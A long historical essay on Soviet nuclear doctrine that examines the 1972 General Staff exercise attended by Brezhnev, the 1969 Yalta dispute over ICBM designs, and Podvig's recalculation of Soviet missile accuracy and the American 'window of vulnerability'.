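Team B acknowledged that its organisers had deliberately picked people with a gloomy view of the Soviet threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee later objected that the group represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates. But the intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in their own estimate of December 1976, writing that Soviet military doctrine treated nuclear war as winnable. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services went further, and wrote that Moscow thought it could survive such a war with enough resources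 to dominate the postwar world. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims as "war-winning".

### The studies of 1968 and 1972

At least one Soviet officer expressed a view in print that was close to the Western theory of mutual vulnerability. According to Time's *Russia Don't Shoot*, Major General Nikolai Talensky of the General Staff wrote in a Moscow monthly while Khrushchev was in power that a nuclear war would kill at least 500 to 600 million people. He saw "no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack" and said that, despite the advantages of surprise, the victim would still have a chance to retaliate. But Talensky was writing for publication, so the studies that Soviet officials kept secret are better evidence.

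The earliest study described in the interviews came from TsNIIMash, the missile institute that Mozzhorin directed. In June 1968 he presented its modelling results to the Defence Ministry's Scientific-Technological Council, with Defence Minister Grechko present. According to Mozzhorin, the models showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war whether it struck first or second.

The first half of that finding matters more, because any hope of victory lay in striking first, and TsNIIMash apparently found that a first strike would fail too. Its source is also notable, because a missile institute had no obvious reason to understate what missiles could achieve.

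The evidence for Mozzhorin's result is a recollection from 1993, and Mozzhorin does not explain what the modellers assumed or what they would have counted as a victory. Tsygichko, the military intelligence modeller, told Hines that the General Staff had carried out major studies of the effects of nuclear weapons, including effects on the atmosphere, in 1968 and 1972. This makes it more likely that people in several parts of the Soviet system were asking the question at about that time, but it does not confirm Mozzhorin's result. Not everyone who heard the answer drew the same lesson from it. According to Mozzhorin, Grechko was still opposing deterrence at the Defence Council meeting thirteen months later.

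The better-known study ended in a 1972 exercise that Brezhnev attended. General Danilevich told Hines and colleagues in September 1992 that the General Staff had run three exercises in the early 1970s to examine the consequences of an American first strike, and that the political leaders took part in the last one. In the computer model, the United States fired 70 per cent of its strategic weapons and the Soviet Union then retaliated.

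The officers told their leaders that the American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, roughly a third of the population, and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. The armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength, and fallout would expose the European part of the country to several times the fatal dose of radiation. The death toll was plausible, since the American Joint Chiefs had expected about the same number a decade earlier from a strike by their alert forces alone. The Soviet officers added that their own retaliation would be even more lethal to the United States, but this does not seem to have reassured Brezhnev or the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, who were "visibly terrified".

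The exercise also included three actual launches of ICBMs with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press a button at the right moment. Danilevich, who was standing next to Grechko, saw Brezhnev turn pale and his hand tremble. Brezhnev asked Grechko several times for assurance: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?"

Danilevich spoke of Brezhnev and the exercise on several occasions, and the details vary.

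| Interview | Participants he named | Losses he recalled | Brezhnev's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990, from notes | Brezhnev | None given | Trembled whenever an exercise required a nuclear decision |
| 21 September 1992, from tape | Brezhnev, Kosygin, Grechko and several members of the government | 80 million dead; 85 per cent of industry; nearly all the armed forces | Pale and trembling; repeatedly asked Grechko for assurances |
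| 13 December 1992, paraphrased summary | Brezhnev, head of state Nikolai Podgorny and other senior Politburo members | All ground and naval forces; all non-strategic aircraft; 80 per cent of strategic aircraft | The damage shocked the leadership as a whole |

Most of these differences are harmless. Both lists of participants could be right but incomplete, and the last record is the interviewer's summary. Danilevich's statements about Brezhnev are harder to reconcile. In 1990 he spoke of Brezhnev trembling in exercises, in the plural, but he later insisted that the political leaders never took part in another one after 1972. He may have been thinking of earlier exercises, or he may have generalized from one vivid memory.

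Danilevich is the only source that Burr and Savranskaya cite for the scene with Brezhnev and the button. Tsygichko remembered a General Staff study in 1972, which gives some support to the existence of the research but not to the account of Brezhnev's behaviour, and he worked under Danilevich's guidance in those years. Danilevich's presence in the room is plausible, because he had been on the General Staff since 1964 and said that he wrote the study's summary. A record of the exercise or a copy of that summary would resolve much of the uncertainty, but Danilevich said the General Staff made sure that few people would ever read the summary.

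### What the General Staff did with the results

Danilevich said that his summary never appeared because its message was too damaging to morale and resolve. "All of the results from this study were buried," he told Hines. Analysts then changed the models so that later studies would upset their leaders less. They added fixed multipliers to allow for American warheads that would fail to explode or miss their targets. They also reduced the assumed share of ground bursts, which produce far more fallout than explosions in the air.

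Such coefficients can have a large effect. If a model starts with 1,000 incoming warheads and an analyst assumes that a fifth will fail and a fifth of the rest will miss, only 640 remain in the calculation. Some allowance of this kind is reasonable. The planners of the first American SIOP put the average chance of delivering a weapon to its target at 85 per cent. The Soviet coefficients are suspect because of the motive Danilevich gave for them. He said that they made nuclear war look more acceptable and "somewhat more possible", and that this attitude lasted until the early to mid-1980s.

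This may help explain a contradiction in Danilevich's testimony. In one interview he said that Soviet planners believed in the country's survival until the beginning of the 1980s, but in another he said that by the 1970s they had concluded there was "no chance in hell that we would survive". Perhaps the few who had seen the original results held the bleak view, while officers who relied on the later models could still hope the country would survive. Danilevich did not offer this explanation, and he may simply have been inconsistent.

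The study modelled only an American first strike. An officer who believed its results could conclude either that nuclear war was hopeless or that the Soviet Union must at all costs avoid going second. Danilevich said that planners drew the second conclusion, which would have alarmed a Western deterrence theorist. From then on, he said, they maximised the proportion of weapons to be used in a first strike, "because the first to strike would be the one to win". In a later interview he said that nobody ever considered a first strike in practice, although there were "mountains of plans" for one in theory. Even if the plans were only theoretical, the General Staff had responded to evidence of the country's vulnerability by planning to strike first, although Mozzhorin's models had supposedly shown four years earlier that a first strike would not solve the problem.

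The studies did not influence what the Soviet Union built, either. Danilevich said that decisions on new forces did not consider what would happen if either side used them. In a comment on his testimony, Hines and colleagues write that Tsygichko also thought the research did not influence decisions until the early 1980s.

Soviet officers were slow to study fallout. In the 1960s only 200 to 250 of their missiles could reach the United States, which they thought too few to destroy the country, so they planned to explode about 80 per cent of the warheads on the ground and rely on radiation for the rest of the destruction. Danilevich said that they did not expect the fallout to reach the Soviet Union and that nobody had researched the question. They later learned from tests that fallout travelled much farther than they had predicted with maps and slide rules.

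The General Staff used this knowledge in the early 1980s, when, according to Danilevich, Fidel Castro was pressing hard for a tougher Soviet line against the United States, including nuclear strikes. Castro changed his position considerably after the General Staff explained what a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. So the General Staff was franker about the effects of nuclear war with a foreign ally than it had been with most of its own officers after 1972.

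Danilevich told the story as proof that both soldiers and politicians in Moscow understood how catastrophic a nuclear war would be. If he remembered it accurately, they did not share Castro's enthusiasm. The story is weaker evidence about mutual vulnerability, because the danger they described to Castro came from Soviet warheads landing on Cuba's neighbour and would have existed even if the Americans had never fired back.

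### Shelters, food stocks and the language of victory

While the General Staff suppressed its worst forecasts, the government kept building shelters and stockpiling food and other supplies in the hope that life could resume after a nuclear exchange. Scientists pointed out that fallout would destroy whatever was left, but the high command still spent enormous resources on the effort. Civil defence was among the programmes that had most impressed Team B.

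Shelters are ambiguous evidence. They might belong to a plan for winning a nuclear war, but a government confident that it could disarm the enemy with a first strike would have less need of them. Deep shelters for the leadership suggest that Soviet planners expected American warheads to arrive whatever they did. They also suggest that Politburo members wanted to survive, which they could have wanted under any strategic doctrine. Tsygichko had little respect for official optimism, but he took the spending on shelters seriously. He thought it showed that the political leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances.

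He was less impressed by the talk of victory. He said that for ideological reasons the Soviet Union had to maintain the official belief that it could win a nuclear war, which he called a "theoretical" concept. Burr and Savranskaya explain that official doctrine held that confrontation with the United States was historically inevitable, even though peaceful coexistence was desirable, and that the Soviet side could win if it came to war. An official who said that nuclear weapons would destroy both systems would have been saying that the capitalists could prevent the victory of socialism by destroying the world. Armies also do not like to tell their officers that the war they are training for would be pointless, and the General Staff had suppressed the 1972 results for that reason.

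Tsygichko said that General Staff planners never developed a working definition of victory because they understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. They calculated how much damage they could do to the enemy and hoped that "pockets" of civilisation would survive somewhere in the Soviet Union. His account is hard to reconcile with Team B's view that the Soviet leadership expected to predominate after the war.

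Some American officials had suspected this. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, told Hines that he had not been sure whether Soviet leaders believed their own "pep talk" about winning. Brown, Carter's defence secretary, thought that the civilian leaders did not believe it. He thought the senior soldiers did not really expect the country to survive either, but still tried to improve its chances. The American armed services were also paying for this kind of damage limitation.

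### Fear of war and acceptance of vulnerability

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, even if the story of Brezhnev's shaking hand is untrue. Danilevich said that Politburo members shied away from authorising the use of nuclear weapons when they considered situations that might call for it. Akhromeev thought such use had to be avoided if at all possible. Tsygichko believed that in a crisis the political leaders, backed by the military, would probably have negotiated to prevent a nuclear war. These men worked in different places and did not always admire the politicians they described. Burr and Savranskaya add that almost all the Soviet witnesses believed the United States was preparing a first strike, so the leaders feared a war they thought might happen.

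Team B was probably wrong on this point, and it also seems to have reversed the order of events. It thought that Soviet leaders were divided in the 1960s and later became convinced that they could win. By Danilevich's account, the confidence came first. Soviet officers of the 1950s reasoned that their country would survive an equal exchange and the United States would not, because the Soviet Union had more territory, a less concentrated population and industry, and certain spiritual advantages. Danilevich said that using nuclear weapons was a real possibility under Khrushchev, whereas under Brezhnev there was "already a fear and an understanding of this thing". Pipes's description fits the earlier period much better than the one in which he was writing.

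But a leader who fears nuclear war may still be willing to fight one. Danilevich thought that past a certain threshold "we would have pushed the button", though he considered this more likely under Khrushchev than under Brezhnev. Burr and Savranskaya describe a leadership that wanted above all to avoid war but would have used any weapon it had if the West attacked. Fear can also lead governments to different policies. To accept mutual vulnerability as a policy, Soviet leaders would have had to decide, for instance, that the armed forces should stop looking for a way to escape destruction, or that the country needed only enough weapons to retaliate.

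There is little sign that the 1972 exercise led to any such decision. Danilevich describes something closer to avoidance. Brezhnev so disliked thinking about nuclear weapons that he left military decisions to the defence minister and gave the ministry a free hand to set its own requirements. After the exercise, the politicians never seriously asked what the General Staff was planning. Danilevich supposed that in a real emergency they would have turned to people who, they hoped, had been thinking about it. He said that the 1972 arms agreement led to a freeze on strategic programmes, but he did not connect the freeze with the exercise. Building had resumed by 1975 or 1976, mainly because the Soviets wanted to get ahead of the Americans.

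The soldiers left in charge did not accept mutual vulnerability as a policy either. When Hines asked how the Politburo and the General Staff had come to realise that nuclear weapons had no military utility, Danilevich replied that neither had concluded this. They had decided only that using them on a huge scale was senseless, because it led to mutual destruction, and had then started to look for other ways to use them.

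Danilevich also said that by the 1980s the General Staff had come to believe that a Soviet strike would itself destroy the Soviet Union, "so that we could not strike at all". This belief goes beyond mutual vulnerability and in one respect undercuts the deterrence theory based on it. If a Soviet attack would have ruined the Soviet Union even without American retaliation, Soviet leaders had a reason for restraint that did not depend on American missiles. An officer who believed this could dread nuclear war as much as any American and still think the Soviet Union gained nothing from the survival of the American deterrent.

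## The 1969 dispute over which missiles to build

Soviet leaders seldom argued about weapons and doctrine at the same time. They came closest in the late 1960s and early 1970s, in a dispute known as the "small civil war", over whether to spend money on building more land-based missiles or on protecting existing ones. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, treats the dispute as a choice between striking first with vulnerable missiles and retaliating with protected ones.

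### Soft silos and accurate missiles

Soviet silos of the 1960s could withstand blast pressure of only about 28 pounds per square inch (psi). Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff ran tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan to find out how easily an attack would disable them. Engineers put real missiles in silos built to operational standards and set off conventional explosives in the ground, 20 metres to more than a kilometre away. They counted a silo as destroyed if its crew could not launch the missile within a few hours and hit the target.

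Tsygichko, who took part, told Hines that silo doors often jammed even after distant explosions. In some soils, the ground wave from a strike a kilometre away could push the silo three metres out of the earth. A single warhead would typically disable two silos less than two kilometres apart.

American missiles were becoming more accurate. Kalashnikov, the missile tester, put the error radius of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, at 4 kilometres in 1960, 2.1 in 1965 and 1.2 in 1970. Building more soft silos was a reasonable answer as long as the Americans had to use a separate missile against each one. Once a single missile could carry several accurate warheads, it could threaten several soft silos. To destroy a hardened silo, an attacker has to land a warhead much closer, which takes more warheads or better ones.

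### Mozzhorin against the Defence Ministry

Mozzhorin said his institute was almost alone in asking for hardened silos. In 1966 Ustinov, then the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting of officials from the Defence Ministry and the ministry that built the missiles. He asked whether keeping the existing silo design had been a mistake, and they assured him it had not. A deputy defence minister reported that the savings had paid for 72 extra missiles. Mozzhorin interrupted to say that they could have had many more if they had built them of wood.

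Some officers also argued that hardening was unnecessary because they would launch under attack. Mozzhorin replied that the leadership took hours to decide much simpler questions. He did not believe anyone would decide in ten minutes, on the word of a duty general looking at a radar screen, to launch missiles that might kill millions. American theorists also valued protected missiles because they gave a leader time to think. Mozzhorin seems to have reached the same conclusion from watching Soviet officials in meetings.

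His opponents also had more respectable arguments. They lacked data on how shock waves travel through soil, and hardening was expensive. Vladimir Chelomei, who headed a leading missile design bureau, claimed that a missile defence would protect the silos better.

At the June 1968 council where Mozzhorin declared that nuclear war could not be won, every other speaker opposed hardening. Grechko stood up during Mozzhorin's fifteen-minute talk and told him, "Don't scare us, we will not act according to your scheme." Mozzhorin said he had no time to present the modelling and asked for another chance to do so. The council therefore heard his conclusion with little of the evidence behind it and postponed the hardening programme.

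Grechko had been a cavalry commander in the Second World War, and the German invasion of June 1941, which caught Soviet forces unprepared, strongly influenced his views. He said in Mozzhorin's presence that the country would not sit and wait to be hit over the head again. In his view, money spent on concrete could have bought missiles, and missiles fired early enough could destroy American weapons before anyone used them. Mozzhorin feared that pursuing greater numbers of missiles would lead to an arms race. He remembered the same invasion, but in his models striking first did not save the country.

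Grechko also opposed mobile missiles, which an enemy must find before he can destroy them. Kataev said that when a scientific committee of the Rocket Forces endorsed a plan for them, Grechko disbanded the committee and stopped work on a missile carried by rail. General Igor Illarionov, Ustinov's aide from 1965 to 1984, also blamed Grechko for the cancellation of a mobile ICBM in 1968. But General Nikolai Kravets, who worked on weapons design and testing in the Rocket Forces, remembered that the programme was dropped after a test that year ended in a massive explosion. Another programme began almost at once, but Podvig finds that its missile also proved unsatisfactory and that the first successful mobile ICBM entered service in 1985. Grechko had been dead for nine years by then, so his opposition explains only part of the delay.

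### The meeting above Yalta

The Defence Council took up the dispute in July 1969. It normally had eight to ten members, two of them soldiers, but this time Brezhnev presided over 50 or 60 people. They met in a forest clearing in the mountains above Yalta, beside a cottage whose residents the KGB had temporarily replaced with its own staff. The best account comes from Illarionov, whom Ustinov had told to take careful notes.

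The council had to choose between two new ICBMs with multiple warheads. Chelomei offered the missile that Americans later called the SS-19, which had six warheads. His rival Mikhail Iangel offered the SS-17, which had four but was better able to survive an attack and still launch. Chelomei praised his design lavishly and treated protection against nuclear blast as unnecessary. Illarionov said the officers paid little attention to the details and compared the numbers.

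| | Chelomei's SS-19 | Iangel's SS-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 6 | 4 |
| Main argument | More warheads per missile | Better survival under attack |
| Principal supporters | Grechko; the Defence Ministry; Sergei Afanasiev, the minister responsible for missile production | Ustinov; Keldysh; Mozzhorin; the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated arms production |
| Missiles deployed in 1985 | 360 | 140 |

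Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, turned the discussion to doctrine. He said that all the debates about missiles came down to whether the country planned to strike first or to retaliate, and that "certain circles" still hoped in vain to destroy the enemy with a single blow. He wanted the Soviet Union to use all its technical skill to guarantee that it could retaliate, since nothing else would deter the United States from firing first. He also argued against a large missile defence, and he had great influence over Brezhnev on such matters.

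Brezhnev was upset that his subordinates had brought him an unsettled dispute. He called a 20-minute recess and took Ustinov and Grechko aside. Illarionov heard him ask, "What kind of position have you put me in?" Aleksei Epishev, the deputy defence minister for political affairs, complained that industrialists were now telling the military which weapons to buy.

After the recess, Brezhnev's council sent the draft decision back for more work. Most participants left, but Ustinov, Keldysh and three others, all supporters of Iangel's missile, stayed to rewrite it. At Keldysh's suggestion, they set out what a strategic missile system had to be able to do, which Illarionov called practically a military doctrine for the country. They also wrote that industry would produce both missiles, because Brezhnev did not want to quarrel with his closest friends. When an official came to Marshal Grechko's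 dacha for his signature, Grechko left through the back door and stayed away for several hours.

Illarionov belonged to the winning side, and his memory was imperfect. In one interview he said that Afanasiev's deputy had opposed Chelomei's missile, and in another that the deputy had supported it. He also recalled that both designs were ready for production in 1969. The documents Podvig used date the start of their development to 1970, so the council was probably choosing between designs on paper. But Mozzhorin also remembered a July meeting near Yalta that decided in favour of survivable missiles, and Kravets, who was not there, was responsible for carrying out its decisions in the Rocket Forces.

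### What the council adopted

Mozzhorin thought the council had adopted deterrence as official doctrine. When Hines asked whether Iangel's supporters had based their case on any concept of deterrence, Illarionov answered, "No, there was no formal concept of deterrence." He said the leadership had not formally accepted the logic of deterrence, which would have required it to make do with a much smaller number of survivable missiles.

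The two men agree more about what happened than about what to call it. The council approved the aim of being able to retaliate but did not decide how much retaliation was enough. In Western theory, that question is nearly as important as the aim itself. But Illarionov's test is too strict, since the United States did not cut its arsenal to the minimum either.

Keldysh's reasoning closely resembles the Western theory. He thought that a Soviet first strike could not disarm the United States, and that a secure Soviet ability to retaliate would deter an American attack. Holding both views means accepting a good deal of mutual vulnerability. He went further than Dvorkin's formula about what the Soviet Union would "not allow", because he also told the Soviet side to give up hope of disarming the United States. But he is not reported to have said that the Soviet Union was safer because the Americans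 could retaliate, or that it should avoid threatening their forces.

There is no evidence that he took the argument from American books. In the surviving accounts, nobody at the meeting cites McNamara or any other Western strategist. The participants argued from the war of 1941, the accuracy of the Minuteman, the cost of concrete and the slowness of their own leaders. He may still have borrowed the argument, since some General Staff analysts knew McNamara's ideas and citing an American would hardly have impressed Grechko. But anyone who knew how vulnerable the silos were could have worked out the case for retaliation without McNamara.

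It is also unclear who had adopted the doctrine. One faction wrote it after most of the others had gone home, and Grechko, the minister who would have to carry it out, signed it unwillingly. Hines found that Grechko then delayed both hardening and mobile missiles for years and kept accumulating vulnerable missiles. Many officers still shared his preference for preemption after his death. Asked about mutual assured destruction, Kalashnikov said the Soviet side had never accepted it, although a plan to launch under attack would have produced the same mutual destruction.

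### American estimates and Kataev's papers

By the late 1970s many Americans believed that the new Soviet missiles were meant for a first strike. The Soviet Union began to deploy ICBMs with multiple independently aimed warheads in 1974, and soon it was adding about 500 warheads a year. American analysts often assumed that it could soon destroy about 90 per cent of the American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. They called the coming period of danger the "window of vulnerability". The idea helped justify new American weapons, including the MX.

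Podvig checked these fears against the official documents and notes that Kataev had kept. The main issue was accuracy, which engineers usually express as the "circular error probable", the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Soviet documents gave a maximum error instead, which is about 2.3 times as large, so Podvig converted the figures.

| | American estimate | Podvig's figure |
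|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first multiple-warhead ICBMs, mid-1970s | 470 metres, later revised to about 400 | 650 to 700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, from 1979 | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 430 metres |
| Hardness of Soviet silos | 5,000 psi, or even 15,000 to 25,000 | 30 to 1,500 psi |
| Soviet ICBMs able to survive an American first strike, late 1970s | About 650 | About 300 |

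In 1974 American intelligence did not expect the Soviet Union to have much ability to destroy silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. Team B challenged this view, and later estimates assumed somewhat better accuracy. The larger error came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began to test improved versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation, which they had expected in the 1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy. Soviet missiles accurate to 220 metres did not enter service until 1988.

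The improved missiles may have been less accurate than Podvig's figures indicate, because Soviet crews tested them over about 6,300 kilometres and the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away.

### Two warheads for every silo

The SS-18 was the largest of the new missiles. By 1983 the Soviet Union had 278 of the improved version, each with ten half-megaton warheads. It could have aimed two warheads at each of the 1,000 American silos and still had 780 left.

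In his model, Podvig assumes that 85 per cent of the warheads work, that one explosion does not disrupt the next warhead's approach, and that a silo fails if the pressure on it exceeds 1,500 psi. By a standard blast formula, a half-megaton explosion on the ground produces that pressure up to about 320 metres away.

By Podvig's figure, half of this missile's warheads land within 370 metres of their targets. The share that lands within 320 metres is then 1 − 0.5^((320/370)²), or about 40 per cent. Allowing for duds, one warhead has a 34 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. The chance that two warheads aimed at the same silo both fail is 0.656 × 0.656, or 43 per cent, so the attack would destroy about 570 silos and leave 430.

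| Warhead and accuracy | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos destroyed out of 1,000 | Silos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SS-19: 0.4 megatons, 650 metres | 12% | 220 | 780 |
| Improved SS-18: 0.5 megatons, 370 metres | 34% | 570 | 430 |
| The same, at the less accurate American estimate of 280 metres | 51% | 760 | 240 |
| The same, at the more accurate American estimate of 220 metres | 65% | 880 | 120 |

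In 1981 American intelligence reported that a well-executed attack could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos, and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. The last two rows of the table come close to those figures, so the analysts' arithmetic was sound, but their estimate of the missiles' accuracy was off by 90 to 150 metres.

By 1978 or 1979 the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on its new missiles, enough to aim two at every American silo, but most of the silos would have survived (first row). The early SS-18 carried some larger warheads, which would have done a little better. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached the capability reported in 1981, and only ten years later. In 1990 its most accurate silo-based missiles carried only 1,140 warheads, too few to aim two at each American silo.

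These figures are rough. Podvig notes that such simple models tend, if anything, to underestimate the attacker, but no Soviet planner could have known in advance that hundreds of missiles would perform as they had in tests. The American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads, so 430 surviving missiles would have carried roughly 950. The submarines and bombers alone could have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy.

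Any window of vulnerability was more likely on the Soviet side. In 1979 only 24 per cent of Soviet silos had the highest level of protection, and 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150 psi. Podvig expects that the number of missiles able to survive an American attack then fell steadily as the United States introduced more accurate missiles with more powerful warheads.

### What the missiles reveal about intentions

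Podvig thinks the Soviet Union did not want to disarm its enemy, rather than wanting to but lacking the accuracy. His best evidence is that Soviet engineers put more effort into helping missiles survive an attack than into making them accurate. They designed the guidance systems of the 1970s so that a missile could launch within three minutes of an attack on its silo. From 1977 to 1979 they used nuclear tests to see how radiation affected missile bodies, warheads and more than 1,000 electronic components. The components were the most vulnerable, and Soviet industry spent years on a costly redesign. Meanwhile it shelved a guided warhead, tested from 1978 to 1980, that would have made the missiles much more accurate.

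The work on survivability is hard to explain if Soviet planners expected to fire all their missiles first, and it fits the aim Keldysh had put to the council. But a government that plans to strike first also wants the missiles it holds back to survive. Podvig also plays down the Soviet interest in accuracy, although he says better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles. Work on a guided warhead resumed in 1984.

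He also writes that nothing in the documents suggests a first strike was an objective. But Kataev worked in the department that supervised the arms industry, and the General Staff kept the war plans, so his papers would probably not record such an objective even if there was one. They are very good evidence of the missiles' capabilities but weaker evidence of how the generals hoped to use them.

### Who set the numbers

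The decision to build both missiles was typical. Kravets said rival designers usually all had their designs approved, so the Soviet Union at one point fielded up to 12 types of ICBM. Kalashnikov repeatedly proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment. Kataev called the result an arms race inside the defence sector.

Industry also made far more missiles than the forces could use. Efim Liuboshits, an analyst at the Rocket Forces' main institute, wrote in 1991 that studies from 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required. Kataev said the navy had up to eight full sets of some submarine missiles, when one and a half would have been enough. American intelligence thought the spare ICBMs were a reserve for reloading silos during a long nuclear war. According to Hines's witnesses, many of them had piled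 up because the factories kept producing.

Hines concludes that the arms industry's desire for steady production was the main cause of the Soviet build-up. The General Staff had one regular seat on the Defence Council, and in 1976 Ustinov removed the directorate for weapons orders from its control. The VPK then received funds directly, and the armed services had to ask it or the ministry for money.

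Andrew Marshall of the Pentagon apparently doubted that industry had set the size of the missile force. His 1991 interview with Hines may help explain why. He recalled that an American review he had helped run had found extensive bunkers for the Soviet leadership. The bunkers made Moscow look serious about fighting a nuclear war, and missile factories had no obvious interest in them.

There are other reasons for doubt. At Yalta the soldiers wanted the missile with more warheads, while the industrialist Ustinov backed the one with fewer. The council made its decision seven years before Ustinov took over the Defence Ministry, when industry was not yet at the height of its power. In *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, the interview record prepared for Marshall's office, OSD Net Assessment, Akhromeev said that military modelling had contributed to decisions about forces, especially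 from the mid-1970s, though many other factors had too.

Podvig's study partly supports the industrial explanation. He finds that the leadership chose its three main missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and save money on converting silos, and that inertia drove the programme after that. His evidence is not wholly independent of Hines's, since Kataev was a leading witness for the view that industry was in charge.

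But Podvig also reports that the plans made during the "small civil war" called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no further growth in that decade. American intelligence was predicting about 10,000 by 1988. The missiles that Kataev's papers list for 1985 carried about 6,450 warheads in total. If industry alone had decided how many to build, the total probably would not have fallen within the planned range. Industry seems to account for the variety of missiles and the full warehouses, but someone in the government set a limit on deployed warheads and kept to it.

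The reason for that limit is still unclear. Podvig thinks the planners mainly wanted more warheads available for retaliation, which makes sense if they expected to lose most of their missiles in an attack. By his own estimate, though, more than 200 missiles with multiple warheads would have survived an American first strike in 1979, carrying around a thousand warheads, more than retaliation required. A first strike needed better accuracy. A government committed to survivability would not have left 500 missiles, some of them without warheads, in the weakest type of silo in 1985, sixteen years after the Yalta meeting.

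## Preemption, launch under attack or retaliation

The General Staff's plans for using its missiles depended a good deal on how fast crews could fire them. General Danilevich said that in the early 1960s crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two to three to attach the warhead. An American ICBM would arrive about half an hour after launch, so crews who started work when the alarm sounded would have been killed before they finished fueling.

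The first silo-based missiles could stay fuelled for only two days before crews had to drain and refurbish them. The next generation, which engineers began developing in 1962, could stay fuelled for six months. Even a fuelled missile took 20 to 30 minutes to launch. In normal times the warheads were apparently kept separate from the missiles. General Varfolomei Korobushin, later a deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that during the Cuban missile crisis a marshal informed the Rocket Forces of a decision to attach them.

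Danilevich said that Soviet doctrine prescribed preemption throughout the 1960s because the slow preparations left little chance of retaliating. In the terms of deterrence theory, the Soviet Union had hardly any second-strike force on land, so its land-based missiles were of little use unless it fired them first. The doctrine of these years is therefore poor evidence that Soviet officers rejected mutual vulnerability, since they seem to have thought that most of the vulnerability was on their own side.

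Preemption also had an obvious weakness. Someone had to order the fuelling seven to nine hours in advance, based on whatever evidence there was by then that the Americans were about to attack. The Americans had a preemptive option of their own, and they might have noticed the fuelling and struck first.

Burr and Savranskaya cite testimony from the 1994 conference in Georgia that Prime Minister Kosygin strongly opposed preemption and even launching on warning, and that he "very categorically prohibited to even discuss that question". They add that preemption was never part of official doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with Danilevich's account unless he meant the General Staff's working assumptions. Kosygin's position left only retaliation, which the generals believed their missiles could not carry out. If he did forbid the discussion, the absence of preemption from political papers is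 weak evidence that the military had given it up.

### What the silo tests suggested about America

The tests at Semipalatinsk from 1964 to 1966 had shown how easily an explosion in the ground could disable a Soviet silo. The charges imitated the blast of a nuclear warhead of at most 500 kilotons. Tsygichko then built models to compare explosions on the ground and in the air, using data from nuclear tests before the 1963 test ban treaty. He found that an air burst 80 metres or more above the ground was only 15 to 25 per cent as effective against a silo as a ground burst. In 1966 he helped to brief the General Staff on the results.

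The military leaders assumed that American scientists had run similar experiments and learned the same thing about ground bursts. Satellite photographs showed thinly covered American silos standing close together. The leaders reasoned that the Americans could not expect missiles in such silos to survive an attack, so the missiles would be useful only if fired before an attack landed. The General Staff concluded that the American ICBMs were *oruzhie pervogo udara*, first-strike weapons, and Soviet officials used that label in internal papers for the next two decades.

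Several steps in this argument are doubtful. The two countries measured damage differently. Soviet testers considered a jammed silo door sufficient, while American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see, and expected to achieve it by smashing the silo doors with air bursts. An American engineer might therefore have considered American silos much safer than a Soviet engineer did. Even if he was wrong, he would not have been planning a first strike.

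The last step, from vulnerable silos to a planned first strike, also left out other explanations. A government with vulnerable missiles may plan to launch them under attack, or accept their loss because it has submarines and bombers. It may also have been saving money. Soviet officials knew that cost was a main reason their own silos were soft, yet they do not seem to have accepted the same explanation for American silos. An American who applied the Soviet reasoning to Soviet silos in 1966 would have concluded that Moscow planned to strike first. He would have been roughly right about the planning, although the main reason for it was more likely that Soviet missiles were slow to launch than that their silos were soft.

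The Soviet conclusion was also roughly right, since the American war plan contained preemptive options. Viktor Surikov, the missile institute's former deputy director, said Moscow had intelligence that the plan provided for attacking Soviet strategic forces on strategic warning, before any Soviet missile was launched. If so, the photographs may have confirmed what Soviet officers already believed.

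Soviet officers' belief that American missiles were meant for a first strike outlasted the facts that had suggested it. In 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that every Soviet silo could withstand more than 1,400 psi and that American missiles had worse protection, which Soviet officers took as a sign of their first-strike role. According to Kataev's papers, as Podvig reports them, two-fifths of Soviet silos were hardened to 150 psi or less in 1979.

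Soviet planners read the thin covers on American missile silos as a sign of aggression, which is some of the best evidence that they knew deterrence theory. That reading makes sense only to someone who already thinks that protected missiles are for retaliation and exposed ones are for striking first. The planners also assumed that the Americans reasoned as they did, a mistake that Team B later accused American analysts of making about Moscow.

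### Launching within a minute

By the mid-1970s crews could launch a missile about 60 seconds after receiving the order and retarget it within minutes. New satellites and over-the-horizon radars gave earlier warning, and an automated system carried orders from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds. These changes made launch under attack possible. Soviet leaders had first discussed it seriously at the July 1969 meeting near Yalta.

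Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, gave Hines and colleagues enough figures to check whether launch under attack would have worked. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the command did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. The table assumes that the leaders take ten minutes to decide and the order takes 13 seconds to arrive.

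| When the leaders start to deliberate | Early missile, 20 minutes to launch | Missile of the mid-1970s, 60 seconds to launch |
|---|---|---|
| At the satellite alarm, 30 minutes before impact | 13 seconds too late | 18 minutes 47 seconds to spare |
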